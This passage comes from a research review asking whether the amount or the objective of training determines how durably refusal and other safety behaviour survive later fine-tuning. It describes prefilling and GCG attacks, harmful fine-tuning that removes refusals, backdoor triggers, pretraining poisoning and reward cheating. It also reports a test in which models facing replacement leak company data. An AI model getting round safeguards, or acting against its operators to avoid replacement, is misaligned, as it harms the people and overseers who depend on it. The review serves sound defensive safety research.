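| 0.1% | 50,000 | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 27.1% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 99.7% | 73.7% |
| 30% | 200,000 | 99.9% | 97.5% |

These results contradict the simplest volume explanation, that more practice at a behavior embeds it more deeply. Questions about "a" made up 99.9% of the total in the 0.1% condition and 50% in the 30% condition. Yet when fine-tuned after 200,000 steps of pretraining, the model from the 30% condition retained far more of its ability to count "a". That ability survived wherever the model could already count "b", presumably because fine-tuning then had little to change.

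The last two rows give some support to the volume explanation. Both models had almost perfect accuracy on both letters before fine-tuning, but the one with four times as much pretraining retained 97.5% accuracy afterward, compared with 73.7% for the other. Longer pretraining may have embedded the counting of "a" more deeply. It may also have made the model more confident about "b", so that fine-tuning produced smaller gradients and did less damage.

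The learning rate mattered as well. The researchers wrote a counting program directly into a transformer's weights, then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps. The counting ability could still be revived after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but after fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining at a low rate could not revive it. The wrapper result therefore applies to fine-tuning at lower learning rates, and the number of steps alone does not determine whether an ability survives.

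In the analogy with safety, refusal is a wrapper around the underlying ability to give harmful answers. The counting experiments always used 10,000 fine-tuning steps before testing revival, so they do not show whether longer fine-tuning would have made the original ability harder to revive.

### Refusal in chat models

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and a direction is a particular pattern across them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal in the chat models it tested depends on one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the model lacks an ability, though they share a common core.

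Post-training seems to build most of the refusal mechanism. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has limited influence on the post-trained model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares a finished model's refusal direction with its closest counterpart at 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so further pretraining did not bring the base model closer to the finished model's refusal mechanism.

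This is consistent with both explanations. The mechanism could be the small connection that the objective explanation predicts, but it also formed mostly during the part of training that used the least data.

Repetitive training data may be one cause of the concentration. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures it by stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

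Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of one independent direction in which activations on harmful requests differ from the average on harmless ones, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The stable rank is 1.09 if one direction has strength 10 and nine others have strength 1, and it rises to 3.25 if the nine others have strength 5. Labunets also applies the measure to the first tokens of the training refusals. There, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 4 if a quarter of them begin with the most common one.

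Labunets fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that opened in between 1 and 16 different ways. With more openings, the stable rank of refusal rose, and disabling the main direction suppressed fewer refusals. The questions and the loss function were the same throughout, so the content of the refusals caused the change. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that varied safe answers outlast stock refusals. However, Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions, so their performance was roughly equal but their amount of training differed.

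Other training methods can also spread refusal across several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that left each of three models with four to six directions that could each cause strong refusal. Several had appeared at different stages of training and were still active at the end. Refusal therefore need not depend on a single direction, but these counts don't measure how much harmful fine-tuning the models would withstand.

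### Three post-training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examine whether the training method affects how concentrated safety behavior is within a model. They cite research that traces most of this behavior to about 50 attention heads or 5% of neurons. They trained three base models in three ways: ordinary SFT; reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the examples explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding; and ORPO, which trains on a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt.

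To locate refusal, Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much each component affected the choice to refuse. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful StrongREJECT prompts that produced harmful answers, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and its scores are shown as ranges where Nguyen and colleagues report several runs.

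| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | Main contributors to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 35.5% | One attention head dominates |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | 31.5% | One feed-forward block dominates |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 28.5% | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% | 52.5–55.0% | Evenly spread |
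| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning SFT | 7.9% | 0.8% | 41.0–43.0% | Uneven, mostly feed-forward |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | 45.0–48.0% | Evenly spread |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% | 55.5–59.0% | Mostly feed-forward |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning SFT | 4.3% | 24.0% | 64.5% | Mostly feed-forward |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | 49.5–57.0% | Mostly feed-forward |

No method produced the same degree of concentration in every model. Even for one method, how concentrated the effect appears depends on the measure. With reasoning SFT, the refusal direction in Llama and Qwen strengthened gradually across the layers, which looks spread out, but a few components still had much larger effects than the rest.

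Concentration also poorly predicted how well the models withstood attack prompts. Refusal was evenly spread in Gemma after both SFT and ORPO, but attacks succeeded 31% of the time against one version and never against the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether refusal survived further training, so their results do not show whether spreading it out makes it harder to remove.

Without MMLU scores for the base models, the results can be used to compare the methods with one another but do not show how much capability each one removed. Reasoning SFT and ORPO scored below ordinary SFT in Llama and Gemma, but reasoning SFT scored highest in Qwen. With only 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Llama's 28.5% after ORPO is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method combined widely spread refusal, intact capability and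 behavior that developers could easily correct.

The paper describes the training data as matched, but the amounts differed. Both forms of SFT used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used 11,179. With three passes and 128 prompts per update, that makes about 469 updates for SFT and 262 for ORPO. ORPO had the lowest attack success with 44% fewer updates, which seems to be evidence against the amount of training being the main factor. But ORPO's prompts appear to come entirely from a safety dataset that supplied only 4,000 of the SFT prompts. If so, ORPO had nearly three times as many safety prompts, each with two responses. The two forms of SFT make a fairer comparison because they used the same prompts, although the reasoning in one of them added tokens.

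### Whether general solutions are more stable

If the objective determines depth, some ways of satisfying it should last longer than others. One proposal is that general solutions are more stable than narrow ones. The work on circuit efficiency found this in arithmetic, where learned rules were more stable than memorized answers. A similar argument may apply to language models. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine needs the tendency to give bad advice and a way to restrict it to medical questions, while a model that gives bad advice about everything needs only the tendency.

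Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behavior broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution with narrower effects. No strong run kept the model better aligned elsewhere while fitting the narrow data at least as well. This suggests that training reaches general solutions more easily, but they are not necessarily harder to remove.

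*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines the removal of misalignment more directly. Differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples at first seemed enough to erase the misalignment. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Broad behavior changes can therefore be easy to reverse in both directions.

How far a change spreads may depend on pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a synthetic task in which researchers raised the share of a misaligned variant in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the models narrowly for eight steps. On the harder of two tasks, the spread of misalignment relative to its local effect rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. If safety behavior works the same way, a small amount of post-training might produce a general solution only when pretraining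 included enough relevant material. An apparent effect of the objective would then depend partly on the amount of that material.

### Whether brief training causes concentration

Brief training could produce a concentrated mechanism even if the objective did not favor one. If refusal develops as features did in Springer and colleagues' linear network, a short run might end after the model has learned only the strongest feature, while a longer run would add weaker features that could serve as backups. But if the strongest feature alone brings the loss close to zero, the gradient shrinks and the weaker features never form, however long training continues. A single dominant direction in a finished model could therefore result from either short training or an objective that one feature nearly satisfies.

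Labunets examined checkpoints of the released OLMo models from different stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and a working refusal direction was present after SFT. Disabling that direction had a larger effect after the later stages than after SFT, so refusal seems to have become more dependent on one direction as post-training continued. If more training built backups, the effect should have become smaller. However, the stages also differed in objective and data, and Labunets cautions that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. In the chemistry experiment, disabling the direction had its greatest effect during a narrow range of training steps, so the result depends on when researchers measure it.

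A better test would be to train copies of one base model with different objectives, using the same prompts, token counts and learning rate. At many checkpoints, researchers would record the loss, the refusal rate, the stable rank of refusal and the total change in the weights. They would also fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on the same harmless dataset and count the steps until the refusal rate fell below a set level.

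If the amount of training determines depth, refusal should keep getting harder to remove as training continues, and the difficulty should be roughly the same for different objectives after equal amounts of training. If the objective determines depth, the difficulty should stop rising once the loss is low, at a level that depends on the objective. Refusal might also become less concentrated without becoming harder to remove, which would make concentration a poor measure of depth.

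The runs would need to cover a very wide range of lengths. If depth grows only with the logarithm of training, as in the one-weight model, slow growth could look like a plateau over a tenfold range. Including safety data in pretraining would allow a much wider range, but it would also change when the model learns to refuse.

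## Experiments that change what is trained and keep the amount similar

If a behavior becomes harder to remove when researchers change what a model trains on but keep the amount of training the same, the amount cannot be the whole explanation. Few experiments make this comparison. Some add training along with the new objective, and others measure how widely a behavior spreads instead of how hard it is to remove.

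### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues observed that safety training can work just by making a model start its response with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to their harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They wrote openings like these into the responses of base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% after "I cannot", and to 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". With the longer opening, Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. No weights changed, so both models had already learned in pretraining how to finish a refusal.

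On harmful answers to 330 requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of both Llama and Gemma was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. This suggests that alignment mainly changed the models' predictions for those first tokens. Qi and colleagues add that people writing examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would rarely think to begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so SFT, like reinforcement learning, gives the model little training in refusing partway through a harmful answer.

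Prefilling attacks exploit this gap. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty. Harmful fine-tuning works similarly. The aligned model assigns the lowest probabilities to the first tokens of harmful answers, so those tokens produce the largest gradients and the model's predictions change most at those positions.

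### Recovery examples

To train the chat model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. Only the refusal counted toward the loss. To preserve the model's other behavior, each update combined 16 of these examples with 64 ordinary instructions and the original model's answers to them. Ten passes through the safety data took 160 updates and used 2,560 safety examples, counting repeats.

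The training raised the KL divergence at later tokens and made several attacks less effective. The attack success rate with forty harmful tokens in place fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the request, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Trying many sampling settings and keeping the most harmful response worked 54.9% of the time against the original model and 11.3% against the new one. The new model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

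These comparisons don't keep the amount of training the same, because the original model received none of the 160 extra updates. A better comparison is between versions that differ only in the maximum length of the harmful openings in their training data. These versions were trained on the same refusals, with the same number of examples and updates. The table shows how often each version continued harmfully after an attacker supplied the first part of the answer.

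| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Extra training with openings of up to five tokens reduced the success rate of the forty-token attack by about 15 percentage points. Using openings of up to 100 tokens reduced it by another 37 points, with no more updates. This is good evidence that a behavior extends as far as the training signal does. The protection also extended somewhat past the trained positions, since the model trained on the longer openings still resisted most attacks that supplied 160 tokens.

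The amount of training at one exact position made surprisingly little difference. With a five-token limit, about 256 of the exposures had a harmful opening of exactly five tokens, compared with about 13 under the 100-token limit. Yet the five-token attack succeeded at almost the same rate against both versions, 3.0% and 2.8% respectively. Training at nearby positions probably helped the version with the 100-token limit.

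The number of recovery examples mattered up to a point. With the 100-token limit and the same total training, Qi and colleagues varied the share of safety examples that began with a harmful opening. Raising that share from 25% to 50% cut the success rate of the 160-token attack from 14.8% to 6.7%, while raising it to 100% cut the rate only slightly further, to 5.2%. This pattern is consistent with a volume effect with rapidly diminishing returns, though it appeared only after the researchers had changed what the examples taught.

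These figures all measure resistance to attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged. Recovery training protected the model far less against fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changes the weights. It helped even less against a backdoor, in which fine-tuning teaches the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears. With the phrase present, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers 80.0% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the original. Neither comparison controls for the 160 extra updates, so additional safety training of any kind could explain why the safety behavior was modestly harder to remove.

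### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also changed the objective of the later training. Their constrained loss limits how far fine-tuning can move the model's predictions at each position $t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The gradient is the ordinary next-token gradient multiplied by

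$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

This weight starts at one and shrinks as the target token becomes more likely than it was originally. If fine-tuning has made a token about 7.4 times as likely (a log ratio of 2), the weight is about 0.04 with $\beta_t = 2$, so learning at that position has almost stopped, but 0.90 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

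The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning with different losses on the same data for the same number of passes. A gradual start means the learning rate rose over the first ten steps. The last column gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics after fine-tuning on that task, to show whether the model could still learn.

| Fine-tuning loss | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Harmful answers after Samsum | Mathematics accuracy |
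|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, gradual start | 89.4% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Constrained early tokens | 29.1% | 23.1% | 37.2% |
| Constrained early tokens, gradual start | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |
| Weak constraint on every token | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
| Strong constraint on every token | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The constraint on early tokens made a very large difference against fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it worked much better with a gradual start. On Samsum, a benign dataset, the gradual start accounts for nearly all the improvement. The main comparison uses a gradual start only with the constrained loss, so it greatly overstates how much the constraint helps against benign fine-tuning.

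A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this loss to protect its models, but anyone with a copy of the weights could use the ordinary loss, so the safety behavior is no more deeply embedded than before. The experiment does show that the same harmful examples, repeated the same number of times, can remove almost all of a model's refusals or very few, depending on the fine-tuning objective.

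Later researchers have largely accepted this description of early-token safety but disagree about its cause. Young attributes it to the harm gradient, Lyu and colleagues to refusals that the base model can already finish, and Bach and colleagues to next-token prediction itself.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Li and colleagues kept alignment training the same and changed the training before it. Their method, model spec midtraining, first trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a written description of how the model should behave and why. It then fine-tunes the model on conversations showing the desired behavior.

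In one demonstration, two specs gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B each received one of the specs, and both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. The copy with the affordability spec came to prefer affordable art and transportation, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The amount of fine-tuning cannot explain the difference, because both copies received the same conversations. The demonstration measured generalization, meaning which value a model applies in new situations, rather than depth.

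A more practical test made the model an email agent that discovers it may soon be replaced and can prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on answers that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. In a reply to readers, one of the researchers said these tests applied midtraining to models that had already learned to follow instructions. The cheese experiment started from a base model, so its order of stages was different.

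Midtraining also adds tokens, which weakens these results as evidence against the volume explanation. In a scaling test, Li and colleagues kept midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples for similar performance. But the total number of tokens may not have been lower. If each example had 500 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, 80,000 examples would total 40 million tokens, while 2,000 examples plus midtraining would total 42 million. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning without midtraining eventually performed as well when there were enough examples with written reasoning, and harmful actions were close to zero either way. More training of one kind could therefore substitute for training of another, at least on a test where both can achieve nearly perfect results.

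Li and colleagues controlled the amount more closely when they compared three specs with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added more detailed subrules. All three used equivalent numbers of midtraining and fine-tuning tokens. Both additions reduced harmful actions and cases where a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning appeared 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The content of the training data clearly mattered when the amount was fixed, though the experiment again measured generalization.

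The method seems to be hard to reproduce in a frontier model. In an informal update, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind describe trying it on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations improved every alignment test, while midtraining improved most of them, and only after many weeks without positive results. Early midtrained models could describe the desired traits better but did not reliably act on them. The team also tried replacing SFT with a form of preference training that added a rejected response to each prompt. The results were only sometimes better, and then only slightly, so changing the objective does not always change the behavior much.

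Evidence that a trained behavior generalizes broadly does not show that it will survive later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach compassion for animals, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI also found that the effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines midtraining on stories about AI, which also raises questions about timing.

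### Changing the instruction around the same data

Inoculation prompting leaves examples of bad behavior in the training data unchanged and adds an instruction asking for that behavior. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the main finding of Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is that models instructed to misbehave during training are less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a similar intervention reduced the broad misalignment that followed from learning to cheat for reward.

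The same target responses, in the same number of examples, can teach a model different things depending on whether the prompt asks for the behavior. If the prompt asks for cheating, training is less likely to make cheating the model's default behavior. But the measure is breadth, or how often the behavior appears outside the instructed setting, so it doesn't show how many steps of further training would remove the behavior where the model did learn it.

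The amount of learning may also differ. Suppose a model would cheat 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to. For a choice between cheating and not cheating, the gradient on the raw score for cheating is one minus the current probability of cheating. Each training example of cheating therefore initially pushes that score up by 0.99 units without the instruction and by 0.10 with it. The instruction makes the update about ten times smaller, so the benefit could come partly from learning less and partly from linking the behavior to the instruction.

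### Equal doses that last unequally

Slocum and colleagues used one pipeline of synthetic documents to implant different facts, so the content varied while the method and the form of the data stayed the same. In their pressure tests, facts that fitted the model's knowledge of the world often held up. Those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, were more brittle, and the amount of implanting cannot explain this difference.

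The amount of earlier training might explain the difference, however. A model taught a false law of gravity has already read about the correct one many times, while a plausible invented event has no such rival. A supporter of the volume explanation could say that the documents about the false law were competing with far more pretraining data than the documents about the event. A supporter of the objective explanation would say that the false law conflicts with everything else the model computes about physics, so the easiest solution is to use it only where the documents require it. To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to vary how often pretraining mentioned the rival fact while keeping its connections to other knowledge the same.

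*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied harmful behaviors introduced during pretraining. At the same dose, 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of four kinds of behavior measurably survived SFT and preference training. Compliance with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes, did not. The paper measured survival after a fixed course of post-training, much as other studies measure survival after benign fine-tuning, except that this training was partly meant to make the models safer. Durability differed despite the equal doses, most likely because post-training supplied many examples against compliance with harmful requests and few against the other behaviors. This is the reverse of the rehearsal problem in the studies of forgetting.

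### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used the most thorough controls. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then ran reinforcement learning on a mix in which these conversations made up 5% and ordinary data the rest, rewarding the model for showing the traits. A baseline started from the same model and used the same compute, but trained only on ordinary data.

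On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score was 0.607 for the trait-trained model and 0.406 for the baseline. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the 5% contained only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

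As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The prompts, share of the data and compute were the same, so the reward must account for the difference. This experiment is the clearest evidence here that the objective matters when the amount of training is fixed, but it measures only generalization.

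Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. When neither model refused, the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

To measure stability under pressure, the researchers added instructions telling the models to adopt a harmful persona. On five health and mental health tests, a persona that gives bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's by 0.119, from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful medical persona improved both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to instructions in general. Both models were trained with the same compute, but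 only the trait-trained model received the special conversations and the special reward, so the result does not show which of the two made it more resistant. The trait data also included health conversations, so the model was tested in a domain that its trait training had covered.

The removal test is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the trait-trained model and a model that had no reinforcement learning. According to their announcement, both received the same harmful data and the same amount of compute. The table gives the change in each score.

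| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the model that had no reinforcement learning, but much less of the damage spread to other areas. This advantage could come from the trait rewards or from having had a full run of reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that large amounts of reinforcement learning might embed some aligned behavior whatever the reward, which would be an effect of the amount of training. Running the same fine-tuning on the compute-matched baseline and the helpfulness-trained model would show how much of the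 advantage depends on the reward.

### Counting only the useful updates

Supporters of the volume explanation can reasonably object that, in all these experiments, equal numbers of tokens or steps do not mean equal amounts of training on the behavior, because many steps barely affect it. A change of objective may work by increasing the number of updates that make the behavior more likely.

Replacing a plain refusal with a recovery example keeps the number of examples the same but can make the training update much larger. Suppose a chat model refuses a plain harmful request with probability 0.99 but recovers from a harmful opening with probability 0.4. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the gradient on the raw score for refusing is 0.01 for the plain refusal and 0.6 for the recovery example, so the update is 60 times larger. On this view, Qi and colleagues trained late refusals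 heavily, while earlier methods had barely trained them.

The reply also fits the other results fairly well. The constrained loss removed fewer refusals because it shrank the updates to the first tokens. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded helpfulness in their control for as many steps as they rewarded the traits, but few of the control steps would have favored honesty or caution over a merely helpful answer.

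Accepting the reply changes the volume explanation considerably, because the training objective now determines which updates count. A behavior can then be deep even if it took up a small share of the training tokens, and adding more of the same data may not deepen it. Once a model refuses plain requests almost every time, further examples of plain refusals produce very few useful updates. Developers would need to find cases the model still gets wrong, as they would under the objective explanation.

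The two explanations still differ on whether the same amount of useful updating embeds a behavior equally deeply under different objectives. Researchers could test this by adding up the gradients that favor a behavior during training, stopping runs with different objectives at the same total, and measuring how many steps of harmful fine-tuning each model withstands. They would have to choose the measure of usefulness in advance, because if they called an update useful only after finding that the behavior lasted, no result could count against the volume explanation.

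Existing evidence suggests that the total size of the updates would not be enough to explain how deeply a behavior is embedded. A document that contradicts basic physics should be harder for a model to predict than one about a plausible event, so it should produce larger updates, at least at first. Yet the implausible beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' study were the brittle ones. Counting the pretraining updates behind the correct physics might explain that result, but it would not explain why Orhan's model forgot random strings faster than ordinary sentences, since the strings did not contradict anything the model had learned well. To explain both results by the amount of training, one would also have to count how much later training incidentally reinforces each memory, which depends on how the memory fits with everything else the model is learning.

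## Experiments that change how much alignment data is used and when

Researchers can test the volume explanation directly by varying the amount of alignment data. Ji and colleagues did this in fine-tuning and found that more alignment data led to a faster rebound. Other researchers have put alignment data into pretraining or midtraining, where it can make up a much larger share of the total. Their results are hard to interpret because the absolute amount of alignment data, its share of training, its timing, and its content tend to change together. For example, starting earlier usually means using more data.

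### Starting safety data at different points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They made safety data by rewriting harmful web pages. Some rewrites kept the facts but explained the danger, and others were a harmful request followed by a refusal. For one set of models, they also labeled harmful text by scattering a special marker through it. They introduced the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the models saw only safe text until then. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

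Under ordinary sampling, the models with the 20% and 60% starts resisted harmful prompts best straight after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe text resisted them worst. A similar pattern appeared after all the models had received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. If the amount of safety data decided the outcome, the model with the 0% start should have been the safest. Assuming the mixture stayed the same once the safety data began, the model with the 20% start saw 80% as much safety data as that model, and the model with the 60% start saw 40% as much.

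Sam and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which was their closest test of how deeply the behavior was embedded. They give three different accounts of which starting point for the alignment data gave the best results after this benign fine-tuning: 20% to 60% in the abstract, 0% or 20% in a figure caption, and roughly 20% in the main text. Only 20% fits all three, so it is reasonable to conclude that a short delay did no harm and may have helped, but not to conclude the same about a long delay.

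Sam and colleagues got a different result when they generated text with a search method that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards those most likely to lead to the harm marker. With this method, the 0% start was safest at all three stages, though not against GCG, an attack that Qi and colleagues also used. Earlier starts also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the models' activations. More or earlier safety data seems to have taught the models to recognize harm better without always making them refuse more reliably.

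Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes timing with amount, but argue that timing must matter too because safety did not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens. This rules out the simplest explanation, that more safety data always makes the model safer. But safety peaked when the safety data started 20% of the way through training, and that peak could come from two opposing effects, with more safety data helping and very early safety data interfering with basic learning. To separate these effects, researchers would need to spread the same amount of safety data as in the 20% run evenly over the whole of training. The reported spread in the results comes from repeated sampling, so it does not show how much two identical pretraining runs would differ.

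Every schedule that included safety data continued it through the end of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of safety data seen only at the beginning would last through hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens.

### Moving the same data earlier

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, held the amount of data fixed and varied when models saw it. This is the control that this question needs, though they used text about music instead of safety data. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry to make them forget. Each model saw 30, 150 or 300 million music tokens exactly once. Models with the same total differed only in how many of those tokens they saw during pretraining instead of post-training.

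Moving music text earlier made the models worse at predicting music right after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues measured the final loss, not how much performance dropped, so the second result can't come from the models having less to forget. Some early exposure was clearly better than none. They conclude that the best split lies between all early and all late, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that retention improved consistently as more data moved earlier, unless they also count performance before the chemistry training.

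Neither version of the volume explanation predicts this result, because the amount of music data and its share of the total were both fixed. The objective explanation doesn't obviously predict it either, since the text and the next-token loss were the same. One could argue that mixing affects which changes to the model reduce the loss, because a model that learns music alongside everything else can't improve on music by damaging its other skills. Timing would then matter because it determines what other data is in each batch.

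Feng and colleagues' own explanation uses a two-layer linear network in which each feature has a strength $ab$, the product of one weight in each layer. If the data call for a strength $s$, the loss for that feature is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-s)^2$, up to a constant, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-s)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-s)\,a.$$

When both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so a feature that is absent after pretraining stays absent in post-training. The network must learn music by changing features that it also uses for other text, and the chemistry training overwrites them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is about music, a music feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$ in pretraining. In a 1% mixture, a feature of strength 20 has an effective strength of 0.2. If pretraining lasts long enough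 to learn every feature with an effective strength above 0.1, the network learns this one, and chemistry text that never activates it cannot change it.

On this account, the amount of early data matters mainly because it gets a feature past a threshold. The protection also depends on the later data, since harmless fine-tuning might leave a refusal feature alone, but harmful fine-tuning consists of requests that activate it. The claim that absent features stay absent is unlikely to hold as strictly for large models as for this network, because post-training seems to build most of the refusal mechanism in chat models.

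In another experiment, Feng and colleagues post-trained every model until it stopped improving. Before the chemistry training, the models had almost the same loss on music regardless of how much early exposure they had, but those with more early exposure forgot less. Those models also had more total exposure, so this is weaker evidence about timing, but it shows that two models can perform equally well on a task and differ in how deeply they have learned it.

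### One percent of documents about AI

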